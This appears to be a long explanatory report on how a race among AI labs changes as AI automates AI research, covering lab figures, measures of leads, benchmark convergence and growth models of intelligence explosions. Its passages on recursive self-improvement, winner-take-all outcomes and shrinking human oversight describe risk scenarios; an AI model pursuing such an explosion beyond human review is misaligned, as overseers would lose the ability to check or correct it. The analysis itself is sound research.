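# How a race among AI labs changes when one pulls ahead through self-improvement

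## The labs, and how AI now helps to build AI

A handful of companies make the most capable current AI systems, called frontier models. The best known of these labs are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. They compete for customers, money, chips and researchers. Since about 2025 they have also used their models to do a growing part of their research. This makes the competition unusual, because a lab with better AI may be able to do AI research faster, and so build still better AI before its rivals do.

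The limit of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. No lab has announced that it has reached this point, but several say they are on the way. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes a common view that the first company or country to get there would gain a lead that nobody could close.

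### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other material, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In post-training, the developers turn this predictor into something useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

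Labs also use reinforcement learning to get models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 made the company confident this would scale. Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models arrived at roughly that time.

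The inputs to AI development are compute, data, algorithms and researchers. Compute means a lab's chips, data centres and electricity, which it has to divide among research experiments, large training runs and serving customers. Data includes text, code and, increasingly, graded tasks for reinforcement learning. Algorithms are the network's architecture, the training method and the techniques for running a finished model cheaply. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less compute, so finding one has a similar effect to adding chips.

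Researchers find algorithms mostly by trial and error. They test ideas on small models and combine the ones that help in one large run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as a chain of steps in which someone has to design the improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit the result into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

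AI helps to build AI mainly by supplying labour. An AI agent, a model that can run commands, use tools and work through a long task, can do a growing share of researchers' and engineers' work. But it can't make chips, and it uses up compute for both its own reasoning and its experiments.

### From tool to closed loop

Automated AI research can mean quite different things depending on how much people still do.

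At the tool stage, a researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them in. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work, dates this stage to roughly 2023 to 2025. At the delegation stage, agents write the code, run the experiments and report back, while people choose the problems and judge the results. In a closed loop, the AI also decides what to try and what goes into the next model, which then takes over the same job.

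Companies don't agree on what counts as self-improvement. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which meets the looser definition. The strict definition seems more useful because it separates two situations with different limits. When people direct the work, their time and attention limit its pace. Once the AI improves itself without them, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on compute and on how quickly the AI finds more efficient methods.

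In late 2026 the leading labs are at the delegation stage. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave better than 60% odds that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

### What the labs report

The most quoted numbers are about code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. (Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.) In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity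 of code and not its quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on the kind of projects they would have been doing anyway, they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to agree with it, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on real tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since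 then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the evidence that people misjudge the tools' effect is harder to dismiss.

Even a correct figure for output per person doesn't measure AI progress, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes up half the time a project needs, and that AI makes the coding 8 times faster and changes nothing else. The project now takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the old time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even with instant coding, it would go only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. In May 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini, had made one important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

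How much labour speeds up progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this far too pessimistic if "uplift" means that everyone at the lab works that many times faster. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up of that kind would be enough to double progress. On this view, even a true fourfold speed-up would be startling, which is a reason to doubt that the survey measured one.

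The labs complain that human attention is their bottleneck. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, people couldn't review it fast enough. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working 6 hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

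Code and hours are inputs to research, so in September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. Anthropic found that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure does not measure how much of the research agenda Claude sets.

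OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. In September 2026 the company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, its agents had worked less in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they were working 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

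The agents' results are uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, with no human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task matters at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

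AI agents are weakest at choosing what to do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

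Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

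How much this matters depends on what drives progress in research. Anthropic argues that big new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work agents do best. If that is right, AI could speed research up a great deal without becoming much good at choosing problems. But a lab could automate nearly all of its coding and gain much less than it hoped if progress depends more on picking the right problem.

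Other companies have offered less detail. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models. The same month in China, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the coming year. She said her team already saw a practical path to it.

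All these companies stand to gain from appearing close to a breakthrough. When Anthropic published its June figures, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted, and critics called its warnings marketing hype. But both Anthropic and OpenAI also published unfavorable figures about their own models, such as the 20% and the 25% above. AI's growing role in building AI seems well established, but it is still unclear how much this affects AI progress.

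### The field in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are in front. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in November. Epoch also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Google is also in the leading group. Behind these three are xAI and Meta in the United States and many Chinese labs, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi. Rankings like Epoch's compare models that outsiders can use, so they may miss models that labs are holding back.

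A few start-ups exist specifically to pursue self-improvement. The AI researcher Richard Socher co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which is named for that aim. Two former Google researchers founded a separate company, Ricursive Intelligence, which wants to use AI to design better chips that would then be used to train better AI.

### One project or the whole economy?

The idea that AI could build better AI is much older than the labs. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the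 last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument doesn't cover who would own the machine or whether others would have one too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated these questions at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be local, meaning that it would happen within one project. He argued that people have improved their tools throughout history, but the brain doing the improving has stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove that limit, because each improvement could make it better at improving itself. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one more on average, and grows exponentially if the number is even slightly above one. The first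 project to cross such a threshold could leave everyone else behind before they had time to react, and rivals might not be able to use its insights, because those would be suited to its own design.

Hanson thought that the world economy might one day double in months or even weeks, but he doubted that a single project could grow that fast alone. Earlier leaps in growth, such as farming and industry, had spread widely, and no small group had ended up with everything. He also thought that intelligence depends less on a few deep insights than on a large stock of accumulated knowledge and tools, which no one team can produce by itself. Because firms buy, copy and trade such things, he expected the leader to keep drawing on the rest of the economy, and the rest of the economy to grow with it.

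Events since then don't fit either picture neatly. The loop is starting in several large companies at once. Each has its own models, chips and unpublished methods, but still depends on suppliers, customers and staff that it shares with the others. One company will presumably get further into the loop first, which raises the question of whether that early start settles the race.

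## What it means to be ahead

One lab can be six months ahead of another, ten points ahead on a benchmark, or far enough ahead that its rival would need a year to catch up. These measures can move in different directions, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a lead is growing.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economist's model of a race between two countries, defines three measures that apply equally well to companies. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

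Let L(t) and F(t) be the capabilities of the leader and the follower at time t. The gap is L(t) − F(t). The lag is the number of months τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t). If the leader stops improving at time t, the catch-up time is the number of months T for which F(t + T) = L(t).

Suppose two labs each improve by 1 point a month on some index, and the follower is six months behind. At month 0 the leader automates much of its research and triples its speed to 3 points a month. The follower does the same six months later.

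| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 3 | 109 | 97 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 118 | 100 | 18 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 136 | 118 | 18 points | 6 months |

The gap triples, but the lag and the catch-up time both stay at six months because this follower retraces the leader's path. This assumes that the follower gets the same speed-up on schedule. If it never does, the gap keeps growing by 2 points a month, and after month 6 the lag grows too, by two-thirds of a month every month.

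The time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped can also differ from its lag, because the follower has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Suppose that half of the follower's 1 point a month comes from its own research and half from the leader's techniques, and that the second half shrinks as the gap closes. By Gan's formula, a follower six months behind would then need 8.3 months to catch up. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months, a figure taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months, because it would retrace the leader's path with more chips than the leader had at the time. These numbers illustrate the model and don't measure any real country.

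Each measure has a weakness. The size of a gap depends on the scale, and nobody knows whether 10 points at the top of an index represent the same amount of progress as 10 points at the bottom. The calendar lag avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect the size of the leader's latest jump. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 scored 60, but the lag would have been 3.4 months whether it had scored 52 or 80.

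Catch-up time is probably the most useful of the three for a leader deciding whether it can pause without losing its lead, but it is also the hardest to measure, since no leader has ever stopped. The gap matters more to someone worried that the leader's AI could break through everyone else's defences.

### Ahead in what?

A lab can lead in the models it has released, the models it has built but not released, the speed of its research, or resources such as chips, money, data and researchers. One kind of lead can turn into another. More resources make research faster, faster research produces better internal models, and the lab releases some of those. So a lab may be ahead for months before it rises in rankings of released models, and the lab at the top of those rankings may already be doing research more slowly than a rival.

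Different labs often hold different kinds of lead. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model, ranks five labs on each ingredient separately. Anthropic comes first for model quality, talent and research automation, but last for data and compute, where Google comes first. Google has the best average rank, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026, arguing that talent and automation count for more. That pick looks good so far, though one correct guess among five labs is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

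Even among released models, it can be unclear who is ahead. In October 2026 Anthropic led in coding but trailed in science, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on a set of real programming tasks, against 42% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra led 63% to 59% on scientific research tasks and 72% to 61% on hard physics problems. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which weights coding and science equally, put the two models at 58 and 57. A modest change in the weights could have reversed the order. Five developers each had a model that came first on at least one of the index's nine tests.

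The following month, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. The paper's benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology. For a race to automate AI research, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the skills that AI research uses, including coding, planning experiments and judging their results.

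It is harder to say whether a lab is ahead when it has a weaker public model but a better internal research system. Suppose Lab A's best model scores 100 and improves by 1 point a month, while Lab B's scores 97 and improves by 2. Lab B is behind on every leaderboard, but it is improving faster and will catch up in three months if both keep their pace. I. J. Good's argument suggests that speed may matter more in the end. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the real labs because Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI publishes how many workdays its agents put in for each human workday, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

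### The gaps in late 2026

Among released models, the top three labs are close together and the rest are well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in October, scored 46, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

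Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at that point. The best open-weight models that people could already download and run, from the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32.

Some of these differences reflect how much computing a model does before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That gap is larger than the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

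Epoch AI's capabilities index can also be used to measure a gap in months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight model had been on average 8 points and four months behind the frontier since January.

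These two numbers are not quite consistent, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Much of the difference probably comes from Epoch's generous rule for catching up, which treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Later in the year, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning with IKEA furniture.

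Chinese models, open and closed, trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from four to 14 months and that every frontier model in that period was American. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 raised the question of whether Chinese models were still behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmark results published by Moonshot, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose which results to publish, and Kimi K3's successor was still 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in October.

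### Evidence that the field is converging

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) makes the most detailed case for convergence. It uses data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. The paper covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, across eight categories including coding, maths and creative writing.

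The analysis covers 106 changes of top-rated model at 12 developers. For each change, it compares how far the old model trailed the best rival in each category with how much the new model improved in that category. When the gap was 10 points larger, the new model improved by 4.8 points more on average, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48 (standard error 0.12). The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

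Chance could produce a pattern like this. If a model gets an unluckily low rating, its gap looks too large, and so does its successor's improvement. When Raman and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also rated the same models on two random halves of a sample of votes and found that noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.1.

The effect looks real, but because the calculation allows for each developer's usual strength in each category, it mainly shows that a lab improves most where its last model was unusually weak. It does not mean that labs close half their distance to the leader with every release. In a further test, Raman and colleagues separated the lab's own weakness from the rival's strength, and a stronger rival did not predict a stronger next model (the estimate was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12). If the leader's advances were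 helping other labs improve, we would expect a positive estimate. The study is therefore better evidence that labs fix their own weak spots than that techniques spread from the leader.

A simpler result from the same paper probably matters more for the race. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Adding models to a leaderboard pushes tenth place closer to first even if no lab catches up, so Raman and colleagues also counted the developers within 100 points of the leader. That number rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, customers also spread their use across more developers. The effective number of developers in use (a count that gives more weight to the popular ones) grew 2.7-fold between January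 2025 and August 2026.

Some differences between the labs persisted. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. For example, Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths.

Raman and colleagues also offer a theory in which gaps close when further investment brings diminishing returns and laggards keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. The first condition might fail under recursive self-improvement, since each advance could make the next one easier. So the theory explains convergence under ordinary conditions but gives little reason to expect it once AI is doing the research.

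### Why close scores can hide a large lead

Benchmarks have a maximum score. Once the leader gets nearly everything right, its score can barely rise, so followers' scores get closer to it whether or not the gap in underlying ability is shrinking.

One of Artificial Analysis's physics tests shows how strong this effect can be. The full version has 70 questions, but seven frontier models had solved 30 of them on every attempt, so the index uses only the other 40. On those, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models also solved all 30 easy questions, their gap on the full test would be about 15 points.

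The whole index changed in a similar way in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (counting Kimi K3.1 Pro) grew from 3 points to 12. Score ceilings may not be the only reason, because the new index also relies more on private questions, which developers can't practise on. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

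Elo ratings have no maximum, but LM Arena can still fail to separate a more capable model from a less capable one. If two models both answer an everyday question well, voters will split between them, even if only one of the models could carry out a week-long research project. The convergence that Raman and colleagues found is therefore in how well models answer the kind of question people bring to the site. It is much weaker evidence about the skills that would speed up AI research.

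Rankings cover only released models, so a follower that matches the leader's best public model may have matched a model the leader finished months earlier.

### How long past leads lasted

OpenAI's early lead was its longest. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models first caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1. Open models caught up with the next generation faster, as DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

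Closed rivals have usually been quicker. The table uses release dates and scores from Epoch AI's index.

| Leading model | Released | Rival that matched or passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), June 2024 | At most 15 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 16 days |
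| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 2025 | 23 days |

The last pair were level within the margin of error. Twenty-three days is also far too short to develop a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Some of these leads may have been little more than differences in release dates.

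The lead among AI models changed repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took it in February, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* predicted that OpenAI's newest coding model would pull ahead in programming. Epoch AI dates the two releases to the same day and scores them within a point of each other. Anthropic was clearly ahead again in June with Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis reported that by September its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on a revised index. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a 3-point lead in November.

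Since late 2024, a lead in released models has rarely lasted more than a few months. But the leading group has changed much less often than the leader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly traded first place among themselves, while Chinese labs have stayed behind the frontier throughout. A follower seems to have good odds of catching up if it is already in that group, and much worse odds if it isn't.

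Nearly all of this happened while people were still doing most of the research. At OpenAI, agents did not begin to do more total work than the research staff until the summer of 2026. Even if automation has begun to make leads last longer, a few months of releases would not be enough to show it.

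## Whether a lead grows when labs share nothing

Many people expect leads to last longer once AI does most of the research, because the gap would widen each time the leader went round the loop. This argument has four premises:

- Better AI speeds up AI research.
- New ideas don't get harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra research.
- Experiments, which need scarce compute, don't become the bottleneck.
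- The gains stay inside the lab that makes them.

Suppose for now that gains stay inside the lab that makes them, and that the labs are otherwise identical, with the same fixed stock of chips. This isolates the effect of the self-improvement loop.

### One lab

Let A be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much AI work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let R be its cumulative research input, all the research it has done so far. Both start at 1. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when R doubles, so

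A = R^r.

Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research a month on the same chips. If κ is the research speed at the start, then

dR/dt = κA.

Differentiating the first equation gives dA/dt = rR^(r−1) × dR/dt. Since R = A^(1/r), this becomes

dA/dt = rκA^(2−1/r).

Each time the software doubles, the AI works twice as fast, but the next doubling takes more research. The exponent r determines how much more. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 1/2, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research and about 70% of the time. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work in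 both cases.

### Two labs, six months apart

We now add a second lab that enters the same loop six months later. Solving the equation gives A = 1 + t/6 for r = 1/2 (with κ = 1/3 per month) and A = 1/(1 − t/24)² for r = 2 (with κ = 1/24 per month). For r = 1, we assume that software doubles every six months. The table shows the leader's level divided by the follower's.

| Returns to research | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
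|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/2 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 |
| r = 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| r = 2 | 1.78 ÷ 1 = 1.78 | 4 ÷ 1.78 = 2.25 | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 |

The ratio shrinks when r is below 1, stays constant when r is 1, and grows when r is above 1. But the calendar lag is six months in every cell. The follower again retraces the leader's path, because a lab's rate of progress in the equation depends only on its current level.

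The self-improvement loop can widen the capability gap that each month of lead represents, but it can't lengthen the lead by itself. For the lead to grow in months, something has to affect the two labs differently. For example, the leader might turn its better models into revenue and buy more chips, or the follower might never automate its research. Leaks would shorten the lead.

This weakens the claim that the first lab to close the loop could never be caught. In this model, the follower reaches every level the leader reached, six months later. During those six months, the leader's AI may be far stronger than its rival's, and how much stronger depends heavily on r.

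### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers cannot observe r directly, so they estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software.

The best-known attempt is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They collected estimates of how quickly software has become more efficient. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation systems it halved every four to six months. For language models it halved every eight months by one estimate, with a 95% interval of five to 14, excluding gains from post-training.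 The cost of running a language model of a given quality fell faster, halving every 3.6 months, partly because hardware became cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for language models.

With that figure, r is above 1 if research effort took more than six months to double. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown.

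Headcount is a weak proxy, though. Labs were also buying far more chips in those years, and some of the gains presumably came from running more experiments. A self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't have that help, so an estimate based on headcount alone would be too high.

Davidson and Houlden's follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adjusts for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. It puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. In the simple equation, each doubling of software would take nearly three times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and about 60% as long if r were 3.6.

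Davidson and Houlden combined this range with two other guesses. The first is that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. The second guess is that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits, which amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

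Davidson and Houlden then ran simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, more than three years of AI progress happened in under a year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. These forecasts hold compute constant, which makes them conservative in one respect, but they assume that nobody slows down to check the AI's work or its safety. Davidson and Houlden put less faith in the specific numbers than in the rough conclusion that progress could easily be three times faster over a year, and could be ten times faster, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

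In a race, the initial jump in speed may matter more than the acceleration that follows. In the r = 1 row of the table, software doubles every six months and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If automation makes both labs eight times faster, the same six-month lag covers eight doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 256, even with no acceleration after the jump. If the labs instead stayed at the old speed but had r = 1.2, the ratio would grow slowly, from 2 at month 6 to 2.19 at month 12 and 2.46 at month 18.

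With both the jump and r = 1.2, the leader's software efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after about seven months, when the follower has been in the loop for one month. No lab's software will become infinitely efficient, so something the equation leaves out must be limiting growth by then.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation leaves out delay, treating each improvement as if it took effect as soon as someone found it. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with research. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time.

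If the generation time has a minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many generations fit and each adds a finite amount. A true singularity requires generations to shorten towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit. In the classic example, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over chip design, and each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI designers. Successive doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole infinite series is over within four years.

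Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can fall that far. A better set of instructions and tools around a model might take seconds to produce, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI a good researcher, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the slow ones produced none.

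A delay in using better AI can shrink a lead considerably. Suppose the two labs in the r = 2 row can put better AI to work only once every three months. At month 18, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2.4, compared with 4 in the smooth equation. At month 24, when the smooth equation gives infinity, the leader's level is 29 and the follower's is 7.5.

Ord finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, become a fast exponential once generations could get no shorter, and level off near some ceiling. For two identical labs, the ratio between leader and follower would then rise, hold steady, and fall back towards 1 as the follower reached the same ceiling. Ord also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. That is consistent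 with the model if the winner can use its lead to achieve something lasting before the ratio falls.

### Whether compute holds everything back

We have assumed so far that research speeds up in proportion to the AI's labour. The need to run experiments may prevent that, because a lab with a fixed number of chips can run only so many at once.

Amdahl's law gives the most pessimistic version. If experiments take up half of a project's time and nothing can shorten them, 900 times as much labour makes the project only twice as fast, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. A hard limit of this kind would also stop leads from compounding, whatever the value of r. Suppose r = 2, but research input grows by one-sixth of its starting stock every month, however good the AI gets. The ratio between two labs six months apart then goes from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78, which is the r = 2 row of the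 table in reverse order.

A milder version lets labour partly replace compute. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and compute equally, four times as much labour on the same chips produces twice as much research. If r counted every unit of labour at full value, it would then have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a discount for this, so their threshold is still 1.

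Eth and Davidson reply to the pessimists that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can support more of them over time. With abundant labour, labs could also run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and catch bugs before a large run. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the *AI 2027* forecasters, who wrote a widely read scenario about self-improving AI. The researchers interviewed thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

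However, it would be risky to rely heavily on this, because full automation in Davidson and Houlden's sense would spread the same chips over 900 times as much labour, far outside anything those researchers have experienced. The other surveys are also uncertain. When five researchers estimated how much full automation would speed up AI progress overall, their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up one by one, the average was 14.

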